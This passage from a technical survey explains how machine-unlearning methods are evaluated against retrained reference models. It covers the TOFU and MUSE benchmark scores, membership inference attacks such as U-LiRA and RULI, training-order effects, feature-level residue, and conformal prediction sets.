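summed over all positions. They then average over texts. The proposal is a plan for future work, without an experiment. They expect it to be harder to cheat than multiple-choice tests, which a model can pass by recognising a sensitive topic and answering vaguely.

Averaging over positions can still hide a remembered fact. If the birthplace token reaches KLoM's upper limit of about 11.5 and the other 19 tokens match perfectly, the answer scores 11.5/20, or 0.58. An answer in which every token has shifted by one standard deviation has a different problem but scores a similar 0.50. Reporting the score and direction of the shift at each position would distinguish the two.

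### Fine-tuning on the retain set only

Repeating the pretraining of a large language model for every evaluation would take far too much compute, so benchmarks add the forget set in a short fine-tuning stage after pretraining. Researchers take a base model that was not trained on the data and fine-tune it on both the forget and retain sets to get the original model. They then fine-tune the same base model on the retain set alone and use this "retain-only" model as the retrained model.

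*TOFU* uses 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and the forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles published after August 2023, with base models that were not pretrained on either.

Because the base model contains no information about the forget set, the retain-only model is a proper retrained reference for this setup. It cannot serve as that reference for a person whose data was in the pretraining text, because the base model has already learned from that data.

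Evaluations of small language models can use several retrained models instead of one, although Maini and colleagues considered it infeasible to train hundreds for one evaluation. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU in about ten minutes. At that rate, training ten models on only the retained data takes under two hours, and the ten models give a prediction interval for every forgotten answer.

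### TOFU's comparison with the retain-only model

Maini and colleagues use a "truth ratio" instead of comparing raw probabilities, because two retain-only models with different seeds can give the same answer different probabilities. The ratio is the average length-normalised probability of five wrong answers divided by the length-normalised probability of a paraphrase of the correct answer. If a model gives the wrong answers 0.36 on average and the paraphrase 0.60, the ratio is 0.6. A model that doesn't know the answer should have a ratio closer to 1. The wrong answers have the same general form as the paraphrase, so a loss of fluency like V's affects both parts of the ratio and largely cancels out.

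They then collect the truth ratios of the unlearned and retain-only models on the whole forget set and compare them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The p-value is called the "forget quality". A high p-value doesn't prove that the distributions match, and the test also ignores which ratio belongs to which question.

The truth ratios themselves still allow a comparison question by question. The difference for each question is the logarithm of the unlearned model's ratio minus the logarithm of the retain-only model's ratio. A negative difference means the unlearned model favours the correct answer more strongly than the retain-only model does, which is under-forgetting, and a positive one points to over-forgetting. The variation among several retain-only models can set how large a difference to tolerate.

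Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show how misleading a change in forget quality can be. They used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU from a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The base-10 logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 would be ideal, but the model still recited forgotten answers word for word. When they used the original answers instead of the paraphrases, the value was −31.05. That figure is hard to explain, because 1% of TOFU is 40 questions, and an exact test on 40 values per model can't give a result below about −22.7, so the recited answers are better evidence that unlearning failed. A p-value of about 0.00001 is still a clear failure on TOFU's test, but it would be a mistake to treat the rise as progress.

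Their alternative, FADE, doesn't depend on a fixed list of answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from each model and compute

FADE = mean of log(p_r / p_u) over the retain-only model's answers + mean of log(p_u / p_r) over the unlearned model's answers,

where p_r and p_u are the probabilities that the retain-only and the unlearned model give to an answer. Identical models score 0, and Cho and colleagues also plot the score that training randomness alone produces. Many unlearning methods ended up farther from the retain-only model than the original model had been. FADE covers wordings that nobody thought to test but, like KLoM, it has no sign.

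Researchers still use forget quality. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) computes it over all deletion requests so far, so the score falls if answers from earlier requests resurface.

### MUSE's signed score

MUSE includes a score that distinguishes under-forgetting from over-forgetting, though only for the forget set as a whole. It relies on Min-K% Prob, a membership inference attack that looks at the least likely tokens in a text. Lee and colleagues use the attack to compare forgotten texts with held-out ones. They summarise the result as an AUC, which here is the chance that a random forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than a random held-out text. The AUC is near 0 for the original model and near 0.5 for a retain-only one. The privacy-leakage score is

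PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retain-only model) / AUC of retain-only model.

A negative score indicates under-forgetting and a positive one over-forgetting. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5% and 5%. These are some of their results for the news articles:

| Model | PrivLeak (%) | Score on retained questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Original | −99.8 | 55.2 |
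| Gradient ascent | +5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | +108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original model on the retain set | −96.1 | 44.8 |

Plain gradient ascent comes within 0.2 points of passing on PrivLeak, although it destroys the model. If a model assigns every text an equally low probability, its outputs can't be used to tell which texts it was trained on, so PrivLeak should only be interpreted alongside a measure of the model's usefulness.

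Opposite errors can also cancel. If half the forgotten texts remain fully memorised and the other half look less familiar than any held-out text, the AUC is 0.5 and PrivLeak is close to 0, even though unlearning failed on every text. To avoid this, an evaluator can compare each text's attack score under the unlearned model with its scores under several retain-only models.

*EvoMU* (2026) warns that results from the Min-K% Prob attack can also depend on how researchers split the data and can vary widely between random samples.

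### Testing the measures themselves

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such measures on models with known training histories. Thirty models were trained on TOFU's forget set in various forms, and 30 were trained without it. A measure's faithfulness is the chance that it gives a random model from the first group a higher score than a random model from the second. Its robustness reflects whether a verdict of "forgotten" remains after the model's weights are stored at lower precision or the model is briefly retrained on the forget set. The maximum for both scores is 1.

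| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Min-K% Prob attack | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Extraction strength, which did best overall, measures how little of an answer the model must be given to complete the rest correctly. The truth ratio is the most faithful measure, which supports TOFU's choice of it over plain probability. Dorna and colleagues questioned privacy assessments like MUSE's because the attack had low robustness. All these results concern whole forget sets, so they don't show how often a measure is right about a single answer.

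Dorna and colleagues also compared unlearning methods on TOFU and found that some removed too much knowledge and others too little. The retain-only model scored 0.31 for forgetting, where a higher score means less knowledge remains. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, scored 0.97, and IdkNLL, which trains the model to say it doesn't know, scored 0.08. Both did badly on privacy, scoring 0.003 and 0.17 out of 1, respectively. SimNPO, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, scored 0.32 for forgetting and 0.63 for privacy, the best privacy score of the eight methods.

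In 2026, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* extended the test to 20 measures, and *Open-MMUnlearning* adapted it to models that also process images.

### When the order of training matters

Developers train language models in stages, and changing the order of the stages changes the resulting model. The Princeton paper *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* argues that this makes matching a retrained model an ill-posed goal for some unlearning methods.

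The team fine-tuned five base models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets: general instructions, TOFU, mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. Their stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages stayed in the same order. The team then applied identical unlearning to all four versions of each model. The forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 similar phrases. These are the scores for gradient ascent:

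| Position of the forget set | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

In the smallest Llama model, the refusals became about 2,700 times less likely when the model had learned them first, but only 1.2 times less likely when it had learned them last. The team also tested SimNPO and the method it derives from, NPO. The most recently learned data was the slowest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Starting probabilities don't fully explain these differences, because some versions that began with nearly identical predictions still diverged.

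A theorem for linear regression with more parameters than data points shows how this can happen. Two models learn datasets A and B in opposite orders, so their weights differ by some Δ_0. Gradient ascent on k forgotten samples with step size η turns this difference, after t steps, into

Δ_t = (I + (2η/k) · XᵀX)^t · Δ_0,

where I is the identity matrix and the rows of X are the forgotten inputs. The difference grows exponentially in the directions that these inputs cover and stays the same in all others. If it grows by 10% per step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The reason is that gradient ascent pushes a prediction away from its label in proportion to the current error, so small differences in error feed on themselves. If both models have the same retrained model as their target, then after enough steps at least one of them must miss it by more than any fixed tolerance.

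The argument covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone, so it doesn't apply to SCRUB and SalUn, which also train on the retain set. The theorem deals with gradient ascent, so the evidence on NPO and SimNPO is purely experimental. The team compared the unlearned models with one another and not with a retrained one, so the results don't show how far any of them was from its target.

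### Does a reference with the same stage order solve the problem?

An evaluator could give each model its own reference, retrained through the same stages in the same order. This would change nothing in the Princeton experiment, because the forget set was a complete stage. Removing it leaves all four versions with instructions, TOFU and mathematics, in that order. The versions therefore share one retraining recipe, and models that end far apart can't all match its result.

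The remedy helps more when the forget set is only part of a stage. Suppose one model learned TOFU before mathematics and another learned it afterwards, and both must forget ten authors. Retraining in the original order gives two different references, so the theorem's conclusion about a shared target no longer applies and the two unlearned models may rightly differ. But the references are fixed while gradient ascent keeps driving the models apart, so a long enough run must take at least one of them away from its own reference. A shorter run could succeed, but the method has no access to the training order, so it provides no way to determine when to stop.

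The comparison is still valid despite this objection, because someone who checks a particular model knows, or can find out, the order of its training stages, and the deviation from a reference with the same order is well defined. However, the result means that one forget-only procedure can't be assumed to work for every training history. TOFU and MUSE both add the forget set in the final stage, where the Princeton team usually found unlearning slowest, so results on these benchmarks may not apply to data that a model learned earlier.

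The team's smaller experiment on wording shows why the reference matters. The team taught a three-billion-parameter Llama model two phrasings of compliance with 40 unsafe requests, and a refusal, in six different orders. It then unlearned one of the phrasings. In four orders, only that phrasing became less likely, which the team calls superficial forgetting. In the remaining two, the other phrasing became less likely too. The second result is better for removing a behaviour, but that is a different goal from matching a retrained model. A retrained model would have learned the other phrasing, which was still in the retain set, so the "superficial" result may be the faithful one by Definition 1.

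### The retain-only model as a comparison point

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, use a retain-only model as a reference but write that it "is not a gold-standard oracle". They note that the retained data may contain information related to the forget set, that the reference depends on one fine-tuning recipe, and that other retain-only models would be equally valid. Related information in the retained data is not a problem if the goal is to match retraining, but relying on a single run is a weakness.

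They studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, with 100 questions to forget and 900 to retain. Before any unlearning, each setup had to pass three checks:

- The original model must get at least 15 percentage points more of the forget set right than the retain-only model, with nearly equal accuracy on the retain set and no question in both sets.
- The scoring program must distinguish right answers from wrong ones.
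- The training code must do what the researchers intended.

All three checks caught problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. One benchmark had 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split put copies of about half the forget set into the retain set. When the prompt left out the answer options, a lenient scoring program gave 87% for the right letters and 84% for wrong ones. Training for a single epoch cut the gain specific to the forget set from 31 points to 2 and produced no error message.

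Khan and colleagues then evaluated 234 unlearned models produced with six methods, three step sizes and three base models. The retain-only models answered 77% to 85% of the forgotten questions correctly. For one base model, random labelling had the lowest forget accuracy at every step size, but at the largest step size its accuracies were also the farthest from the retain-only model's.

Of the 234 models, 170 kept at least 70% accuracy on the retain set. Among these, 132 (78%) were closer to the retain-only model in forget and retain accuracy than the original model was. But 159 (94%) were farther from it than the original model was in their activations, the values inside the network. This suggests that most of them reached similar accuracy through different internal computations. It is unclear how serious this is, because each setup had only one retain-only model. Training a second one with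 another seed would show how far apart the activations of two correct models normally are.

In a further experiment, models were trained on several orders of the answer options, so that they had to learn the answer and not just its letter. On one benchmark, when unlearned models answered a question wrongly in one order, they answered it correctly in all the other orders 25% of the time, compared with 6% for the retain-only model. The retain-only model had answered 18 of the 100 questions wrongly, so its 6% is a single question. If its true rate were also 25%, the chance of a result this low would be about 4%. On the other benchmark, the rates were 9% for the unlearned models and 7% for the retain-only model.

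## What a match with the retrained model leaves untested

A deviation within the tolerance shows that the unlearned and retrained models give a sample's correct label nearly the same probability. The models may still disagree about the other classes or process the image differently internally, and someone may still be able to tell that the sample was deleted. Further tests can detect these differences, but most need more models than the basic comparison, and some respond to differences unrelated to the forgotten data.

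### The probabilities of the other classes

Suppose a retrained and an unlearned model give these probabilities for a forgotten picture of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Unlearned | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

The deviation is zero, so by Definition 1 the picture is faithfully forgotten. But the retrained model's second choice is dog, an understandable mistake, while the unlearned model's is truck. Random labelling could cause this if it relabelled the picture as a truck and training happened to stop when the probability of cat reached 0.60.

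The total variation distance measures disagreement over all classes as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here (0 + 0.33 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.33. If two models give the true class the same probability p, the distance can be at most 1 − p. Comparing only true-class probabilities can therefore miss a distance of up to 0.03 when p is 0.97, but up to 0.98 when p is 0.02. Comparing all classes matters most where the retrained model gives the correct label a low probability, for instance when the forget set contains most of a class.

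The distance needs only the raw scores the evaluator has already saved, so it is worth adding to every evaluation. The distance between each retrained model and the average of the others shows how much disagreement is normal. If a picture has a small deviation but an unusually large distance, the method has matched the retrained models' confidence in the correct label but distributed the remaining probability differently among the other classes.

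### Telling unlearned models from retrained ones

In their age-prediction competition, Triantafillou and colleagues scored each forgotten photograph by how well a simple rule could separate unlearned from retrained models. They recorded the photograph's log-odds under both kinds of model and tried many rules. Some rules use one cut-off to split the models into two groups. Others use two cut-offs and assign models whose log-odds fall between them to the group with the narrower spread, which can catch an unlearning method whose log-odds have the right average but vary too little.

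Let a be the share of unlearned models that a rule mistakes for retrained ones, and b the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The rule's estimate is

ε = max{ log((1 − δ − a) / b), log((1 − δ − b) / a) },

where δ is the allowance from the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning. The photograph's ε is the largest estimate from any rule. With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and a negligible δ, the two logarithms are 1.50 and 2.08, so ε is 2.08. A rule no better than guessing gives 0. The competition's forgetting score halves a photograph's points for every further 0.5 of ε, then averages the points.

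The competition used 512 retrained models and 512 unlearned models, with the unlearned models all derived from a single original. For the later analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues used 1,024 of each, with a separate original for each unlearned model, and usually repeated the estimate 20 times. In the most rigorous version, this requires 20,480 original models and 20,480 retrained ones.

The gap in forget accuracy was a poor guide to the forgetting score, because methods with similar gaps often had very different scores. Some photographs had an ε close to the maximum of about 6 under nearly all of the 12 methods compared. The two methods with the best forgetting scores largely disagreed about which photographs were hardest to forget.

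A single photograph's ε is also noisy, because it is the highest of many estimates, one for each decision rule. If three of 1,024 retrained models and one of 1,024 unlearned models lie beyond a rule's cut-off, that rule alone gives an ε of about log 3, or 1.1, and the difference could easily be chance. When Triantafillou and colleagues chose the rules on one set of models and tested them on another, the forgetting scores improved somewhat and the ranking of methods stayed the same. As with KLoM, a control that compares two groups of retrained models shows how high ε gets by chance.

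The test is worth adding when hundreds of models are available, as in a precomputed benchmark. Like KLoM, it doesn't show the direction of a difference. If the mean deviation is within the tolerance but ε is high, the unlearned models may have the wrong spread, or the difference may be small in probability but large compared with the noise. If the deviation is outside a fixed tolerance but ε is low, retrained models probably vary so much on the sample that the tolerance is too narrow.

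### Telling forgotten samples from unseen ones

An outsider usually has access only to the unlearned model. The privacy question is then whether they can tell that a picture was deleted rather than never used in training.

U-LiRA, the per-picture attack described earlier, tests this. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, to get enough models that had unlearned each picture and enough that had never seen it. From each network they unlearned 40 different sets of 200 pictures, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these to fit the distributions and attacked the other half.

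*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RULI, an attack with separate tests for privacy and efficacy. The privacy test compares models that have unlearned a picture with models that never trained on it but have unlearned other pictures. The efficacy test compares the same unlearned models with models that never trained on the picture and have not unlearned anything. The attack uses 90 trained models, and each picture has each role in about 30 of them.

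Naderloui and colleagues describe U-LiRA as comparing unlearned models with retrained ones, and its pseudocode does this. But in the main experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the comparison models had all unlearned other pictures, so in practice U-LiRA was close to RULI's privacy test.

The choice of pictures mattered more than the choice of attack. Most randomly chosen pictures are ordinary and hard to identify as training data even in the original model. Naderloui and colleagues used a standard membership inference attack to find 600 CIFAR-10 pictures that a model had strongly memorised and 600 that it had not, and combined them in one forget set. The table gives the percentage of forgotten pictures that each attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of unseen pictures, averaged over ten runs; guessing would score 1%. The ℓ1-sparse method prunes the smallest weights and fine-tunes the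 rest on the retain set.

| Attack | Pictures attacked | ℓ1-sparse | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, from one class | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| U-LiRA | Memorised | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| RULI | Random, from one class | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| RULI | Memorised | 1.4 | 11.8 |

Against SCRUB, U-LiRA's result rose from 1.1% on random pictures to 8.6% on memorised ones. Switching to RULI on random pictures raised it only to 1.7%. An evaluation that used only random pictures would have suggested almost no risk for anyone.

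Average measures missed the same problem. In a single run on the mixed forget set, SCRUB and a version of gradient ascent with added fine-tuning had nearly equal gaps in forget accuracy (7.5 and 7.75 points). But RULI identified 8.5% of the memorised pictures after SCRUB and 22.8% after gradient ascent. On Tiny-ImageNet, an attack with one rule for all pictures identified 1.0% of the memorised pictures after SCRUB, while RULI identified 10.9%. That test had only 250 unseen pictures, so a 1% false-alarm rate means two or three pictures, which makes the exact percentages uncertain.

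Unlearning also damaged memorised pictures that nobody had asked to delete. After SCRUB, the CIFAR-10 model classified 97.6% of the retain set correctly, but only 70.1% of the memorised pictures in it. A retrained model scored 99.8% and 96.2%. After ℓ1-sparse, accuracy on the memorised retained pictures was 45.1%. The deviation can also reveal this if the evaluator computes it for retained samples and reports the memorised ones separately.

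Per-sample attacks are worth adding when the deletion is for privacy, and they should focus on memorised samples. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that testing 1,200 pictures with 30 unlearned models each takes about 270 times the compute of training one model if U-LiRA is used, and 36 times if RULI is used. They also estimate that RULI takes 1.2 times the usual compute per model, so the 90 models in their main experiments would take about 108 times the compute of training one model.

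If an attack identifies a sample that Definition 1 counts as faithful, the tolerance is too wide to protect privacy, and the evaluator should look at the sample in log-odds. If a sample is outside the tolerance but the attack can't identify it, unlearning has probably changed the model's output for unseen pictures in the same way. The model then differs from a retrained one, but the difference doesn't show which pictures were deleted.

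### How over-forgetting can reveal a deletion

These attacks respond to unusually low confidence as well as unusually high. Suppose models that never trained on a picture, but have unlearned others, give it log-odds of about 2 (a probability of 0.88), with a standard deviation of 0.5, while models that have unlearned it give about −3 (0.05). Anyone with such comparison models can easily tell that the picture was deleted, even though the released model no longer classifies it correctly.

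When unlearning makes a model confidently wrong about a forgotten picture, the mistake draws attention to the picture it was meant to hide. Triantafillou and colleagues call this the "Streisand effect". Ordinary pictures are especially exposed, because a retrained model would still recognise them and a confident mistake stands out.

Over-forgetting doesn't reveal the deletion if confidence falls just as much on unseen pictures. This may partly explain why RULI's two tests gave different results on random pictures of one class. For ℓ1-sparse, the privacy test was right 51.7% of the time, close to guessing, while the efficacy test was right 65.6% of the time. For SCRUB, the figures were 53.3% and 65.1%. Both methods had changed the model's outputs in ways that retraining would not, but those changes were little help in telling which of these pictures had been in the training data.

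### A useless model that passes

Georgiev and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an unlearning method ruins a CIFAR-10 model so completely that it would give every class a probability of 0.10 for every picture. Like MUSE's privacy-leakage score, U-LiRA can't detect this failure. U-LiRA's accuracy would be 50%, the best possible result for the unlearning method.

Comparing the unlearned model with retrained models shows the failure. If the unlearned model gives a forgotten picture a probability of 0.10 and a retrained model gives it 0.95, the deviation is −0.85 and the picture is badly over-forgotten. A few pictures would still count as faithful because retrained models also give them probabilities near 0.10, but the unlearned model's accuracy on the retain set would be about 10%.

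| Test | Comparison group for models that unlearned the sample | Models in the main experiments | Does the constant-output model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-example ε | Retrained models | 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained per estimate | No |
| U-LiRA | Models that never saw the sample but unlearned others | 256 trained, 10,240 unlearned | Yes |
| RULI, privacy | Models that never saw the sample but unlearned others | 90 trained, then unlearned | Yes |
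| RULI, efficacy | Models that never saw the sample, without unlearning | The same 90, before and after unlearning | No |

Hayes and colleagues excluded models that failed the unlearning method's own success criteria, so they would probably have discarded such a model. But that protection came from the filter, not the attack, so anyone who reports a U-LiRA result should also report retain and test accuracy.

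### What can remain inside the model

An image network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer turns the features into raw scores. A ResNet-18 has 512 features but, on CIFAR-10, ten scores, so at least 502 independent directions in the feature space have no effect on the output.

*Erased, but Not Gone* proves that models with identical outputs can have different features. Let h be a forgotten picture's features in a retrained model, W the matrix of the final layer, and z a non-zero vector with Wz = 0. An unlearned model with features h + z gives the same scores as the retrained model, because W(h + z) = Wh. The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not what real unlearning methods leave behind.

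The team behind the paper removed all 5,000 airplanes from CIFAR-10 and trained ten reference models without them, plus one more as a control. To compare features, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). X and Y hold the two models' features for the same pictures, with one row per picture and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. XXᵀ then shows how similar each pair of pictures is in the first model, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. The score is

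CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖),

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and each norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two models have the same pattern of similarities.

They also ran a "linear probe", which keeps the features fixed and trains a new final layer on all ten classes, airplanes included. High accuracy on airplanes shows that the features still separate them well from the other classes. These are some of the results:

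| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | CKA with retrained models on airplanes | Probe accuracy on airplanes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 0.580 | 98.20 |
| Retrained control | 0.00 | 0.800 | 45.14 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 0.517 | 46.02 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.00 | 0.603 | 70.24 |
| Amnesiac (relabels the forget set) | 0.00 | 0.087 | 74.68 |
| POUR-P (changes the features directly) | 0.00 | 0.627 | 83.38 |

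The reference interval for pairs of retrained models was 0.777 to 0.836, and all seven unlearning methods in the study scored below it. The probe also needs a reference, because it recognised 45% of the airplanes even in the retrained model. That model's features were learned from other classes but still separate airplanes to some extent. Only accuracy clearly above 45% suggests that an unlearned model has kept something from its training on airplanes.

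The methods rank differently on CKA than on the probe. SCRUB nearly matches retraining on the probe, but its features are less similar to those of the retrained models than the original model's features were. POUR-P has the highest CKA of the four methods in the table and the highest probe accuracy. A low CKA therefore shows that the features differ from those of a retrained model, but not that they contain more information about airplanes.

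The team also measured how quickly the models relearned the class from five airplane pictures. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90% accuracy on unseen airplanes, after 44 to 48 epochs. Models unlearned with selective synaptic dampening needed 25 to 35 epochs. Models unlearned with SCRUB needed 4 or 5, but by then they had lost all accuracy on the other classes. Models unlearned with Amnesiac never reached 90%, despite their high probe accuracy. The results suggest that fast relearning is a practical risk for some methods, but probe accuracy alone doesn't predict it.

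The outputs in these experiments differed from those of the retrained model. The membership inference attack scored 26.3% on the retrained control, 40.2% on SCRUB and 4.9% on selective synaptic dampening. Deleting a whole class also makes Definition 1 easy to satisfy. The retrained model gives "airplane" a probability near 0, so every airplane counts as faithful once the unlearned model's probability for that class is below the tolerance. Comparing the probabilities of the other nine classes might have shown that some of these methods don't match retraining, without the need to look inside the network.

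Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, tested nine unlearning methods on larger deletions, removing 100 to 300 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. One method, pseudo-labelling, gives each forgotten picture the label of the retained class to which the original model gave the highest probability. When this method was used to remove 100 random classes from a ResNet-50, the resulting model had a forget accuracy of 1.0% and a retain accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 0% and 76.0% for the retrained model.

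To test the features, Kim and colleagues used them to identify bird species in a separate collection, giving each picture the most common label among the five pictures with the most similar features. Accuracy was 43.4% for the original model, 43.3% after pseudo-labelling and 36.9% for the retrained model. Pseudo-labelling had changed the model's answers but left its features almost as useful for identifying birds as before. For several methods, unlearning only the final layer gave similar results to unlearning the whole network, which suggests that those methods mainly change the final layer.

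They also found that all nine methods produced models whose features were more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. This is weaker evidence because an unlearned model, unlike a retrained one, starts from the original's weights, so some extra similarity to the original would be normal even after perfect unlearning.

Both studies removed whole classes. Kim and colleagues note that CKA isn't sensitive enough for single samples, because deleting one picture hardly changes the pattern of features. Feature tests are most useful when the forget set is a whole class or a large related group, and when other people will receive the weights or reuse the features for a new task. If the outputs match but the probe does much better on the unlearned model than on retrained models, someone with the weights may be able to recover the class. If only the CKA is low, the unlearned model's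 internal structure differs from the retrained model's, but there is no evidence yet that it kept the deleted information.

### Labels that remain plausible

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. The evaluator runs the model on labelled held-out pictures and finds the cut-off that 90% of their true-class probabilities reach, with a small correction for the number of pictures. For a new picture, the set contains every class whose probability is at least the cut-off. If the new pictures come from the same source as the held-out ones, about 90% of the sets will contain the correct label.

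A model can misclassify a forgotten picture and still have the correct label in its set of plausible labels. Suppose the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25, and an unlearned model gives a forgotten picture of a cat 0.60 for dog, 0.30 for cat and 0.10 for truck. Forget accuracy counts this prediction as wrong, which could be mistaken for successful forgetting, but the set contains both dog and cat.

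Keeping a forgotten picture's correct label in its prediction set is a failure only if a retrained model would have excluded that label, and for a random forget set it usually wouldn't. A retrained model treats forgotten and held-out pictures alike, so about 90% of its prediction sets should contain the correct label for both. If it classifies 60 of every 100 forgotten pictures correctly, at least about 30 of the 40 it gets wrong must still have the correct label in their sets. An unlearning method that removed the correct label from every set would be over-forgetting.

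A clear departure from 90% in either direction is the more useful sign. If 98% of the unlearned model's sets contain the correct label, the model has probably under-forgotten, and if 75% do, it has probably over-forgotten. The size of the sets also matters, because the constant-output model, with a cut-off of 0.10, puts all ten classes in every set and so always includes the correct label.

When the true-class probabilities are available, the sets add little for a single sample, because a label is included only if its probability reaches the cut-off. The sets are useful when users of the model will see several possible labels, or when no retrained model exists, since the expected 90% is known in advance for a random forget set. If a sample is faithful but only the unlearned model's set contains its label, the probability may be close to the cut-off, or the two models may have different cut-offs.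 A large difference in cut-offs shows that unlearning has changed the model's confidence on unseen pictures.

### Defining success as indistinguishability from a control

The guessing examiner from (ε, δ)-unlearning can also serve as a more general definition of success, with any suitable control model in place of the retrained one. Unlearning succeeds if no examiner with the permitted access can do much better than chance. The examiner's advantage is

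Pr[answers "unlearned" when the model is unlearned] − Pr[answers "unlearned" when it is the control].

The examiner's advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for always being right. If both kinds of model are equally common, the share of correct answers is (1 + advantage) / 2, so RULI's 65.1% accuracy against SCRUB in the efficacy test corresponds to an advantage of 0.30.

The main argument for this definition is that it doesn't depend on one score chosen in advance. A wrong second choice, too narrow a spread or leftover features each count as a failure once the examiner can observe it. The evaluator must also state what the control is and whether the examiner gets one probability, all the outputs or the weights. Hayes and colleagues recommend this precision because many unlearning papers don't say what an attacker is assumed to know.

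Nobody can test every possible examiner, so a low advantage is evidence only about the examiners someone has tried. A better examiner may achieve a much higher advantage. Hayes and colleagues themselves warn that a weak attack's failure is little evidence of how well a model has unlearned.

Another objection is that an examiner can distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one for harmless reasons. In the experiments by Naderloui and colleagues, ℓ1-sparse left about 60% of the weights at zero. Anyone who sees the weights can tell such a model from an ordinary retrained one without learning anything about the forgotten pictures. If the examiner has access to the weights, a method may therefore fail the definition even though it has removed all trace of the data.

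Using models that have unlearned other samples as the control avoids this problem, because they have the same side effects. But the constant-output model passes this test, so an evaluator with the resources should also use retrained models as a control. If the examiner can tell the unlearned model from retrained models but not from models that unlearned other samples, the method has changed the model in a general way, and the next step is to check its accuracy and its deviations on retained data. If the examiner can also tell it from models that unlearned other samples, the model still reveals something about the deleted ones, and for a privacy request it isn't ready for release even if every deviation is within the tolerance.
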